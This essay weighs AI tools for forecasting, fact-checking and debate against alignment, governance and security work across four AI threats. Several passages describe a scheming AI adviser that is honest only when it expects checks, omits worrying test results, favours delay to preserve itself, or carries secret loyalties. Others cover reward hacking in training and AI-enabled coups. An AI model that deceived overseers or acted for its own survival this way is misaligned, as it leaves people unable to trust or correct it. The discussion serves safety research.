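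Speakers can protect their rating by being vague. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at 25% can look foolish, while one who calls the risks "real but manageable" can never be wrong. A tracker that scores only accuracy rewards the vague executive. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to celebrate people for making predictions at all, and a tracker could do this by showing how many checkable claims each person has made. Forethought expects politicians to respond to such tools with subtler language, but still expects the overall effect to be good, because the origin of a claim would be hard to fake.

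The strategy also needs an audience that cares about accuracy. A commenter on Forethought's essay suggests that most of the work may be motivating people to seek the truth at all, since people who feel threatened often care more about showing loyalty to their side. A poor rating might even help a politician whose supporters distrust whoever published it. A poor rating would probably hurt a company more, because its investors lose money when they believe false statements.

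MacAskill and Moorhouse offer reasoning for this strategy but no experiment, so it has less direct evidence than the first strategy. Researchers could test it fairly easily by telling half of a group of pundits that software will publish their records, scoring everyone privately, and seeing whether the half who were told become more accurate or merely more vague.

### Cost, speed and control

Suppose a team costs $2 million a year. It could advise 50 leaders at $40,000 each or run a website for a million people at $2 each. Advising leaders is better value only if helping one leader does more than 20,000 times as much good as helping one visitor to the website. That is plausible when the question is whether to start a training run, because the visitors have no say in it, but less plausible when the question is whether a legislature will pass a law.

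The number of leaders who change course may still be tiny. If the team did as well with its 50 leaders as Hjort and colleagues did with the mayors they invited, about two would take a measure they would otherwise have skipped. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the measures cost much more than a letter.

Advising decision-makers privately is probably the fastest approach, because one meeting can be enough to show the right person a forecast. Changing public opinion and then the law usually takes years. If the most important decisions come within the next year or two, a public website may be too late to affect them.

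On the other hand, leaders of AI companies least need outsiders to build tools for them. Their companies see the newest models first and have plenty of computing power, which Forethought expects to become a main limit on building such tools. A donor who funds a company's forecasting tool may therefore bring it forward by only a few months. Opposition parties, small regulators and newspapers can't build their own tools as easily, so a donor could make a much larger difference by funding tools for them.

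A private adviser that needs an AI company to renew its contract also has a reason to soften bad news, and outsiders can't compare its forecasts with what happened. A wider worry is that the tools could strengthen people who already have too much power. Qureshi points out that the most powerful actors get better technology by default, and recommends both wide access and special help for key institutions so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. Forethought raises the possibility that an elite could keep good information for itself and deliberately leave everyone else confused.

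Finnveden includes opposition parties among the groups that should get powerful tools at the same time. He also suggests a government agency, non-partisan in practice as well as in name, that would use AI to inform decisions or check whether other parts of government were using AI honestly. Because people might not trust such an agency if their opponents were in power, he suggests that groups with different politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI. If these AIs tended to agree, each group would have a reason to believe their answers without having to trust the other groups.

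Wide access to the tools would only partly check the powerful, because even outsiders with excellent tools would lack AI companies' internal test results. MacAskill and Moorhouse want automated researchers to search public information for broken corporate promises and treaty breaches, though they warn against exposing military weaknesses in ways that make conflict more likely. Such searches would miss a company that quietly ignored an alarming test, unless the law or an inspector forced it to disclose the result.

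### Matching the strategy to the decision

Aiming the tools at key decision-makers works best when a few people have to decide soon and have no strong stake in a particular answer, as when an AI company is choosing between two monitoring methods. It works less well when the company is deciding whether to slow down, because competition can keep even a well-informed company from doing so. A forecast that bears on that decision may do more good if the company's rivals, its regulator and the press can read it too.

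Aiming the tools at the public is better when legislators will make the decision, public opinion has time to influence them, and voters lack a specific fact they would act on. For example, a voter who wants AI to slow down could act on learning that a local representative opposed mandatory audits. Where voters already know enough but care more about something else, an organiser who gets them to attend meetings will achieve more than a better fact-checker.

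Scoring public figures is the best choice when they make checkable claims and depend on an audience that minds being misled. It also suits funders who don't trust the people in charge, because it doesn't need those people to cooperate. It helps little with a danger that nobody has discussed in public yet, because there are no statements to score.

A funder can sometimes serve both decision-makers and the public with one tool. A forecasting service could take questions from officials who have a decision coming up, publish its answers and keep a public record of its accuracy. Officials would get help with the decision, and voters and journalists could see which forecasts the officials had when they made it. Confidential questions would still need a private version of the service, and an independent inspector could track its accuracy.

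## Which AI threats does epistemic AI help against?

Better judgement can prevent errors, but it helps less against malice or competition. All four threats involve some mixture of error, malice and competition, in widely varying proportions.

### Misalignment

Finnveden argues in Forethought's *Project ideas* that trusted advice on how likely a model is to be misaligned would make an AI takeover significantly less likely, because he expects a takeover to come mostly from people underestimating the risk. AI could also help draft treaties and design monitoring systems.

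The essay *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes a more ambitious use of epistemic AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that people may lose control of the process. The essay suggests that companies and governments could use AI systems to analyse policy, and that good systems would notice if an uncontrolled explosion were likely and recommend against it. The essay quotes Wei Dai, who sees this as a possible plan for someone who trusts AI of roughly human ability but fears the transition to much stronger AI.

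The adviser is also an AI, and its training may not make it honest. Developers train a model by rewarding answers that people like or that turn out to be right. An honest model earns those rewards, but so does a model with other aims that answers honestly whenever it expects someone to check. The two behave alike until someone asks a question whose answer nobody can check, such as whether the company's next model will be safe. The second model can then give whatever answer serves its aims. It could do this without lying, by leaving out a worrying test result or dwelling on the benefits of keeping to schedule.

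A good forecasting record doesn't rule out deception by a scheming AI. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Finnveden says such an AI could probably mislead people even about the near future, where forecasts are easiest to score, if it recognised the situation as rare and important. For example, a model could match the best forecasters on Metaculus for years and still mislead a company about an important training run.

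In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its next model is dangerous. An honest adviser would correctly call 90% of safe models safe and wrongly call 20% of dangerous ones safe. In 1,000 such cases, it would approve 630 safe models and 60 dangerous ones, so its approval should lower the company's estimate of the chance of danger from 30% to about 9%.

But the company probably used similar methods to train the adviser and the new model. Suppose that whenever the new model is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that the adviser is also misaligned and approves it regardless. The adviser then approves 180 dangerous models instead of 60, and its approval lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to 22%.

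A warning would usually be more credible than an approval, because a model that wanted people to build dangerous AI would have little reason to argue against it. But a model that cared about surviving would have a reason to recommend delay whether or not delay was wise. The essay on intelligence explosions quotes David Mannheim's point that an AI working on its successor is guaranteeing its own replacement.

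Even a model that never lies may know things it doesn't report. Finnveden notes that an AI trained to predict share prices could form all kinds of useful hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only the predicted prices. Research on "eliciting latent knowledge" tries to get a model to report what it knows even when nobody can directly reward it for honesty. Finnveden prefers this kind of work to making models more capable, since a misaligned model could probably use its hidden abilities in a takeover attempt while people couldn't use them for defence.

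Epistemic tools therefore depend on some success in alignment, but not a complete solution. The essay on intelligence explosions assumes AI advisers that are powerful but not superhuman, and at least somewhat aligned. A company could compare models from different developers and check a sample of their claims. Finnveden suggests testing whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related topics with an AI. If they systematically get worse, the AI may be misleading them. A tool that only traces citations requires even less trust, because anyone can open the source.

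People can also undermine the advice. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI companies have an incentive to train away a model's concerns about AI development. It also warns about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves a patient's health rather than every wish and also has duties to the public. If some groups listen to cautious models while others use reckless ones, the cautious groups may conclude that they have to race after all.

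A commenter on the essay asks whether anyone could build such an adviser without making AI more dangerous. Feedback on long-term strategy is scarce, so a good strategic adviser might need to learn from sparse data as efficiently as people do. An AI that could do that would probably also be much more capable at other things, so its advice might come no earlier than the danger it was supposed to warn about.

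Technical alignment has the clear advantage against this threat because it works on the cause, and any success also makes AI advisers more trustworthy. Governance can make a company act on a warning that it would otherwise ignore for fear of falling behind its rivals. Security makes it harder for a rogue model to copy itself to outside computers, and this protection works even if nobody believes a forecast.

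### Misuse

Qureshi guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation or failing to find a better option. That is a good reason to expect better tools to help on the whole, but it is less reassuring for engineered pandemics, where a few malicious people could be enough to cause one. If one person in ten million would release a deadly virus given the chance, a product with a billion users would have about 100 such people, and their choice wouldn't come from a factual error that a fact-checker could correct.

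Epistemic AI can still help people defending against attackers make fewer errors, even though it does nothing to change an attacker's mind. An AI company, for example, has to decide whether to publish a model's weights, and it can't take them back once it has. A forecast of how much the model would help an amateur make a virus bears directly on that decision, and the company's leaders don't want a pandemic. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on vaccines and which laboratory supplies to control.

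Epistemic AI, as defined here, excludes the AI tools that would stop an attacker more directly. For example, Forethought recommends systems that would prevent people from ordering the genetic material for a new pandemic virus, and systems that would detect an outbreak early enough to contain it. Counting these as epistemic AI would greatly overstate how much the field helps against misuse.

Some epistemic tools could also help attackers. A research assistant that compares policies for a minister might also compare attack plans for a terrorist, unless its developer prevents it. The attacker may even be easier to help, because a minister has to persuade colleagues, find a budget and wait for a vote before acting, while an attacker working alone does not. Qureshi considers fact-checking much safer to build than tools that depend on strategic planning or persuasion, so a cautious funder can avoid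 much of this risk by choosing carefully which tools to fund.

Alignment that only makes a model follow its user's intentions does little against misuse, because the user intends harm. Developers also have to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Security matters more against misuse than against misalignment, since a thief who steals a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Governance can require suppliers of genetic material to screen orders and AI companies to test models before release. Most money aimed at misuse would probably be better spent on governance or security than on epistemic AI.

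### Power concentration

Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. It describes three dangers. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust. A small group could have exclusive access to AI powerful enough to plan a coup or carry out cyberattacks.

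Better judgement can help prevent a coup only by changing what other people do, because the person attempting it isn't making a mistake from their own point of view. A legislator might use an AI research assistant to discover that a routine procurement contract would let one official command a whole fleet of military drones. Reliable information could also help resistance spread, because officers are more likely to refuse an illegal order if they expect other officers to refuse. A coup's early supporters may also be making a mistake if they expect to share power with a leader who will soon no longer need them.

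The greatest risk is that the tools help the plotters more than anyone else. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this "epistemic power concentration". Whoever has the best tools can use better information to make money and win political contests, then use what they gain to stay ahead. Because power is relative, giving everyone better tools doesn't necessarily help. If an AI company gives the public a good forecasting tool but keeps a version a year more advanced for itself, the public will be wiser, but the company's advantage may still grow.

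Wide access is the usual remedy, and Qureshi recommends it, but it conflicts with restricting access, which is the best protection against misuse. Giving every opposition party a powerful strategic planner makes a coup harder but also makes a terrorist more likely to get one. A fact-checker avoids most of this conflict because attackers gain little from it. As a compromise, riskier tools could go to a limited number of institutions that distrust one another, such as courts, auditors and rival parties.

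Finnveden suggests that an early public demonstration of AI that is excellent at forecasting and strategy could help while taking fewer resources. It could alert people to the advantage that AI companies are about to gain over everyone else. Legislators might then demand more transparency, and other institutions might hurry to develop their own ability to check AI systems.

An adviser with a secret loyalty would mislead people in much the same way as a misaligned one, but to serve a person's aims instead of its own. Alignment research that can detect hidden aims would therefore help against this threat. Ordinary success at alignment might not, because it could give a would-be dictator more obedient troops. Security can stop outsiders from tampering with a model, but locking up the best models can also leave fewer people in control of them. Governance is the most direct defence, since laws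 can specify who commands military AI and require several people to approve important orders.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup attempt would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If so, preventing coups also reduces some of the risk from misalignment.

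### Gradual disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. Companies and officials will feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and competitors who give in will displace those who resist.

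People could gradually lose influence to AI without anyone intending it, so epistemic AI could help by making the problem easier to notice. A forecasting tool could show where a trend leads, and a research assistant could work out which decisions still depend on people. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because the pressures in one area spill over into others. For example, people might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy while companies use their growing wealth to influence the state.

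Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, is more optimistic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If alignment succeeds, he expects leaders to have truthful, superintelligent assistants that would warn them if they were heading for catastrophe. He thinks the leaders should be able to agree on a response, because only a few dozen people would control the leading countries and AI companies. He also argues that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth, because they will still own the companies and can tax whatever AI systems earn. He guesses that if alignment succeeds, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

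Davidson's argument depends largely on truthful advice, so his optimism is partly a case for epistemic AI. It is a weaker case for funding epistemic AI, because he expects leaders to get truthful assistants anyway once alignment succeeds. He also thinks much of the work on this threat can wait, because the threat would develop slowly enough for people to study it and respond with AI's help.

Truthful advice may not protect people from the effects of competition. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that a race to the bottom could happen even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. One company's directors might take a week to consider each of their AI's recommendations, while a rival lets its AI act at once. If speed wins customers, an honest AI adviser might correctly tell the slower company's directors that the company will go bankrupt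 unless they give up more control. Good advice to each company could then speed up a process that harms everyone.

People also might not want the truth. In the most convincing version of the threat that Davidson can construct, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, and most people choose assistants that play down what humanity is losing. Some companies sell truthful assistants, but other people deny that these are more truthful and ignore rigorous studies showing that they are. The popular assistants remain accurate about things people can check, so they could do very well on forecasting benchmarks while giving terrible advice about the future.

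In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) also criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback loops that make things worse and a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people would organise and fight back, perhaps long before AI became powerful enough to displace them. Their reaction would depend on how they interpret AI as well as on what it does, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing.

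If Jedlička is right, people may react strongly with or without epistemic AI, and its role would be to help them react to the real problem. Forecasts could also change what they predict. If people trusted a warning that humans were losing influence, they might resist enough to prevent the loss, or despair enough to bring it about. Forethought thinks this would become a serious issue only if forecasters were very trusted.

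Relying on AI advice could itself be a form of disempowerment, because an official who signs whatever an AI recommends is no longer really making the decisions. Marchal and colleagues note that people already use language models for both personal and highly specialised advice, and Forethought worries that heavy users will gradually lose the ability to think critically. Finnveden adds that people have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If AI makes all the decisions, people could become much worse at reasoning without losing any influence, so they would have less reason to improve.

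Personal assistants could make people's mistaken beliefs permanent. Finnveden imagines people asking an assistant to protect them from being talked into views they find reprehensible. Some of those views might be correct, and the assistant would keep people from ever learning that. Communities could also pressure their members to use such filters.

Davidson replies that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This is a fair point about the quality of decisions, but people would need to be able to tell that the AI is well aligned. It would be safer to hand over decisions that people could later take back, and to keep enough human expertise to know when to do so.

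People may be somewhat less accurate when they use AI to check a guess than when they copy its answer, as happened in Ming's small study. But copying is the habit most likely to weaken their judgement over time.

Governance again has the most direct methods, such as taxing AI companies, spreading their ownership more widely and reserving certain decisions for people. Alignment helps if AI systems serve the people who would otherwise lose influence, but an AI could be perfectly aligned with a company or a ministry that no longer needs those people. Security does very little because this threat doesn't require anyone to break into a system. Epistemic AI is probably more useful here than against misuse, if people still have the power to act on what they learn.

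### Is epistemic AI the robust choice?

| Threat | Alignment | Governance | Security | Epistemic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Works on the cause | Can force companies to act on warnings | Makes it harder for a rogue model to spread | Prevents mistakes if the adviser is trustworthy |
| Misuse | Little, apart from training models to refuse | Can require screening and testing | Protects weights from thieves | Helps defenders, but some tools help attackers |
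| Power concentration | Can expose secret loyalties, but may give a dictator obedient AI | Can limit who commands AI | Prevents tampering, but may keep AI in few hands | Helps people resist if they have good enough tools |
| Gradual disempowerment | Helps if AI serves ordinary people | Can preserve people's income and role | Very little | Gives warning, but may encourage dependence |

Epistemic AI offers some help in every row, so supporters can present it as the robust choice for someone who doesn't know which threat is greatest. An invented example with scores shows when that argument holds. Suppose a donor can spend the same amount on alignment or epistemic AI. Each score is the good the money would do if a given threat were the only one.

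| Threat | Alignment | Epistemic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10 | 4 |
| Misuse | 1 | 2 |
| Power concentration | 1 | 4 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2 | 5 |

The weight a donor gives each threat affects alignment's score much more than epistemic AI's. If all four threats get equal weight, alignment averages 3.5 and epistemic AI averages 3.75. If misalignment gets 70% of the weight and the others get 10% each, alignment averages 7.4 and epistemic AI averages 3.9.

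Against the three threats other than misalignment, alignment averages 4/3 and epistemic AI averages 11/3. If misalignment gets weight *w* and the other three split the rest evenly, the two approaches tie when 10*w* + (4/3)(1 − *w*) = 4*w* + (11/3)(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 0.28. Alignment therefore scores higher when misalignment gets more than 28% of the weight, which is only slightly above the 25% it gets when all four threats are weighted equally.

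The result also depends on the scores. If misaligned advisers cut epistemic AI's score against misalignment from 4 to 2, its equally weighted average would fall to 3.25 and alignment would rank first. Equal weights also favour epistemic AI, because its best score is against gradual disempowerment, which Davidson considers far less likely than two of the other threats. Someone who roughly followed his guess might put 40% on misalignment, 40% on power concentration, 16% on misuse and 4% on gradual disempowerment. Alignment would then score about 4.6 and epistemic AI about 3.7.

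"Robust" is also ambiguous. Epistemic AI's lowest score is 2 and alignment's is 1, so a donor who wants the highest guaranteed score would choose epistemic AI. But a donor might instead want to limit how far their choice could fall short of the alternative. If misalignment turns out to be the only threat that matters, epistemic AI scores 6 points lower than alignment. Alignment never scores more than 3 points lower than epistemic AI. By that standard, alignment is more robust.

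The scores may be too low for epistemic AI, and nobody has measured them. How much risk each option removes per dollar is harder to estimate. Governance could also score fairly well against all four threats, so a donor who values breadth shouldn't compare only epistemic AI and alignment research.

Epistemic AI's four benefits also tend to fail together, because each needs people to adopt the tools and act on what they learn. Helping a little against every threat is therefore different from diversification, where an investor owns shares in unrelated companies so that one can fail while the others do well. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter describes good epistemic outcomes as roughly the product of how much people try to understand and how effectively they can. By that description, better tools don't help if people don't try at all.

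Suppose the scores above already allow for a 50% chance that nobody adopts the tools. Epistemic AI then scores 8, 4, 8 and 10 if people adopt them, and zero against every threat if they don't. Four separate projects, one against each threat, with the same possible scores and independent 50% chances of success, would have the same average benefit, but the chance of achieving nothing would be about 6% instead of 50%. A donor who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either option. A donor who chose epistemic AI to reduce the risk of backing work on the wrong threat has instead taken on a large risk that nobody adopts the tools.

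Funders can reduce the problem by supporting tools for different users. An AI company might ignore a forecasting service while journalists make good use of a record of the company's broken promises. But many of these tools would still run on models from the same few AI companies, so a hidden flaw in one popular model could mislead all these users at once.

Epistemic AI helps least if alignment fails and nobody notices. AI strategic advisers are a poor hedge against this because they would be least trustworthy when people most needed a warning. Strong security around the model weights or legally required human inspectors would be a better hedge because neither has to rely on a model's advice. Among epistemic tools, the best hedges are those whose answers people can check themselves, such as citation tracers.

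## Is epistemic AI a rival to alignment and governance work, or an input to it?

Epistemic AI competes with alignment and governance work for funding, but the work itself is harder to separate. Some research belongs to both epistemic AI and alignment, and some epistemic tools are valuable mainly because alignment researchers or treaty negotiators would use them.

### Research that belongs to both fields

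In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Finnveden counts scalable oversight and eliciting a model's latent knowledge as epistemic work. One reason is that it is easier for developers to measure whether a model has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

Suppose a model writes 50,000 lines of monitoring software for an AI company, and nobody has time to read it all. An alignment researcher wants to know whether the model hid a flaw in the code, so that training can discourage such behavior. The head of the company wants to know the same thing before installing the software. They would use the answer differently, but both need the same method for getting a reliable one.

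There may be no perfect method for eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) takes a pessimistic view, focusing on questions about things that the person asking can't observe.

This overlap makes budgets harder to compare. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Geoffrey Irving's organisation, Resolution. Irving led the 2018 paper that proposed AI debate, a well-known form of scalable oversight. Any of the grant spent on such research counts as alignment funding and, by Finnveden's account, as epistemic AI funding too.

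### A debate, step by step

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing an equally capable opponent's lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 507 people in five experiments. Each person first saw two statements about an unfamiliar technology, one true and one false, and chose between them. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had already debated the statements, each defending a different one. In each of three rounds, both copies wrote up to 100 words at the same time, then read each other's arguments. The person read the whole debate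 and chose again.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, accuracy changed little (from 51.3% to 48.8%). Comparing these changes overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started ten points lower. After the experiment, the debate group was about nine points more accurate than the single-adviser group, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

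An earlier experiment found a similar gap on a subject people already had strong opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were skeptical of the scientific consensus. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

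The single adviser did the most damage when it argued for a falsehood to people whose initial judgement was right. Only 49% of those judgements were still correct afterwards. A company that asks one AI whether to delay a training run takes a similar risk, and it could cheaply ask a second AI to argue the other side.

Companies could also act on the judgements that judges are confident about and send the rest to experts. When Carro and colleagues combined their debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence. These confident judgements made up 27.6% of the total. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy, while letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

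People are too slow to judge the huge number of answers a model gives during training, so weaker AI models, which are less dependable judges, would have to do most of the judging. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation. They had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a second agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. In three of the five model pairings they tried, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. It didn't help in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to repeat the criticism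 instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying on a debate. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

### Training a model by debate

Researchers at Google DeepMind have used debate to train a model as well as to check its answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a maths problem and a copy of it criticises the solution. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

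When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised its peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave a peak of 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Staying accurate for longer matters more than the small gain at the peak, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

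In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though some valid objections need more space. Length also helped AI beat elite human debaters, so debate tools for officials should probably limit length too.

Researchers can measure these effects because maths problems have known answers. Finnveden warns that what works for a technical question, such as whether some code contains a hidden flaw, may not work for a political one, such as what would follow from a deal between the United States and China. He wants separate experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth about political questions. These experiments are more urgent than tests of AI alone, because researchers can later test a model trained only on old data but can't make people forget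 the past few years.

### Where epistemic tools feed safety work

The fields also overlap in a framework from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. In a 2025 essay, he argues that avoiding loss of control depends on three things, and that AI can help with all of them.

| Factor | Meaning | What epistemic AI can add | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | Learning to develop more capable AI safely | Finding errors in alignment research | The research itself, and better security |
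| Risk evaluation | Tracking and forecasting how dangerous a development would be | Forecasts, and analysis of safety tests | Access to the model and the test results |
| Capability restraint | Holding back when safety requires it | Advice on when to stop, and on which agreements could work | Laws, enforcement and the will to stop |

Epistemic AI fits most naturally into risk evaluation. Carlsmith singles out forecasting because people can train and score it quantitatively. But he considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety, and most of that research falls outside epistemic AI.

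The three factors also support each other. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that AI-run research could produce evidence of danger even if it never solves the alignment problem. For example, an automated team might discover that a common training method makes models hide their mistakes, and a forecaster could estimate how likely the next model is to do the same. The forecast would give researchers more time to look for a better method only if the company responded by delaying that model.

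Carlsmith's framework gives less support to tools for the general public. Its fourth category, "backdrop capacity", covers things like a society's overall wisdom, health and quality of institutions. He thinks its effect on loss of control is too diffuse for safety efforts to focus on. A general fact-checker belongs mostly in this category, while a forecast of whether a particular model will resist shutdown counts as risk evaluation. Someone could accept his whole argument and still fund very little of what advocates call epistemic AI. But his framework is only about loss of control, so it doesn't rule out a fact-checker as a defence against other threats.

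Timing matters for both kinds of work. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to greatly improve safety but can't yet take power from people. He isn't sure this period will exist or last long. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) similarly recommends handing safety work over to AI when it is only slightly more capable than the work requires. If the useful period lasts a few months, a company will lose much of it by waiting until then to build an oversight tool and persuade staff to use it, which is a reason to start early even if the first tools are poor.

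### From an estimate to a treaty

Public examples of AI forecasts changing a law or treaty are hard to find, but a hypothetical one shows what the tools could contribute to governance. Suppose two governments are considering a limit on the size of training runs. Each would gain 40 units by breaking the limit undetected and lose 60 if caught. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating has a positive expected gain when 40(1 − *p*) is more than 60*p*, or when *p* is below 40%.

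Suppose a government's advisers guess that inspectors would catch 30% of violations of a treaty limiting data centres, so the treaty looks useless. The government then tests an AI system that searches chip sales, electricity records and satellite images for hidden data centres. In each of 20 trials, one team hides computers and another uses the system to look for them. The searchers succeed in 11 trials, or 55%, and the treaty now looks enforceable.

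A good research assistant would warn the minister that 20 trials are not many. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so cheating might still be worthwhile. If the minister ordered another 80 trials and the rate stayed at 55%, the range would narrow to about 45% to 64%, which is above 40%.

The other government has to believe the result too. If it still thinks the chance of getting caught is 30%, it will plan to cheat whatever the true figure is, so the two governments would do better to run the trials together. Diplomats then have to agree on inspections, and legislators have to approve the treaty. The tool and this work make each other more valuable, because the estimate removes one reason for giving up, and nobody would have needed it without negotiations.

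In Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's terms, the system that searches for data centres is a coordination tool. Epistemic AI estimates how well that system works and advises on whether to trust the estimate. A budget for "AI for treaties" could therefore go mostly to work other than epistemic AI.

Forecasts can also hinder governance. An official who sees the very low estimates for a US–China treaty might decide not to fund research on verification, even though a lack of verification could be one reason the chances are so low. A more useful tool would also estimate how the chances would change if verification worked.

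### Do tool-builders know what researchers need?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that relatively weak AI tools could plausibly double the speed of alignment research, and might at best make it five to ten times faster. But Wentworth thought that most people who tried to build such tools had never worked on the hard problems, and often built tools to avoid them, so they tended to speed up the wrong step. Wentworth could program an experiment in hours or days, but needed weeks or months to work out which experiment was worth doing.

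If a researcher spends 10% of the week on programming, a tool that doubles programming speed saves 5% of the week and raises output by about 5%. Even a tool that made programming instantaneous would raise output by only about 11%. If the researcher spends half the week deciding what to test, a tool that cut that time by a fifth would raise output by the same amount. AI has become far better at programming since 2023, so deciding what to test probably takes up a larger share of the remaining work.

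Wentworth advises doing alignment research first, then building a prototype for a handful of particular researchers and seeing whether they get more done. One idea is a tool that displays what good researchers keep track of in their heads, such as which assumption a proof currently depends on. One reader replied that some of the most useful research tools, such as search engines and spreadsheets, came from people with no special knowledge of the fields they helped. That is true, but a donor needs to know what to add to the tools that already exist.

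### Plausible but wrong research

A tool can also help researchers make mistakes faster. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) discusses Wentworth's scenario in which an AI company asks its models how to align a much more capable successor. The models give an answer that looks good but is wrong. The company can't safely test the answer on a superintelligence, so it believes the answer and carries on. This happens because the models learned to give convincing answers faster than they learned to give correct ones, not because they planned to deceive anyone.

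Demski's evidence was that AI kept producing proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove. That evidence is now out of date, since AI has solved one of the Millennium Problems. But this danger is easiest to remove in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof, though not whether the proof's definition of "safe" covers everything people care about.

Demski wants safety researchers to help make AI more coherent, even if this also makes it more capable. For instance, a model that uses a fact correctly in one conversation should use it in every other conversation where it matters, and its answers should make clear when it lacks information. Demski thinks safety researchers and AI companies share an interest in this and should exchange ideas about it.

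Several commenters disagree. In a numerical example from one exchange, a project brings forward the abilities that help safety research by three days and the dangerous ones by one day, which gives researchers two more days of AI help before the danger arrives. One commenter thinks the true ratio is one to one, because forming correct beliefs about unfamiliar, complicated subjects is the main thing AI still needs to become dangerous. In that case, researchers gain no extra days of help, and everyone has one day less to prepare. The same commenter jokingly suggests that if safety researchers only wanted better AI assistants, they could wait six months.

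Demski replies that the number of days is the wrong measure, because companies will race anyway and will make fewer fatal mistakes if their AI gives honest assessments. But Demski concedes that sharing such research would be a bad idea if companies ignored their own AI's doubts about whether to proceed. This is a real worry, since people at the leading companies voiced such doubts in 2026 and the race has continued.

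Funders can avoid part of this dispute by paying for tools that find errors without making the underlying model more capable, such as software that compares each claim in an AI-written alignment paper with the experiment's raw data. Such software would help every kind of AI research somewhat, but it would speed up the most dangerous kind much less than a better model would.

### Measuring conceptual reasoning

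Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. In much of the work that makes AI more capable, they only need to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they can run experiments and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He expects AI to automate empirical alignment research first and then to help people find better ways of judging conceptual research.

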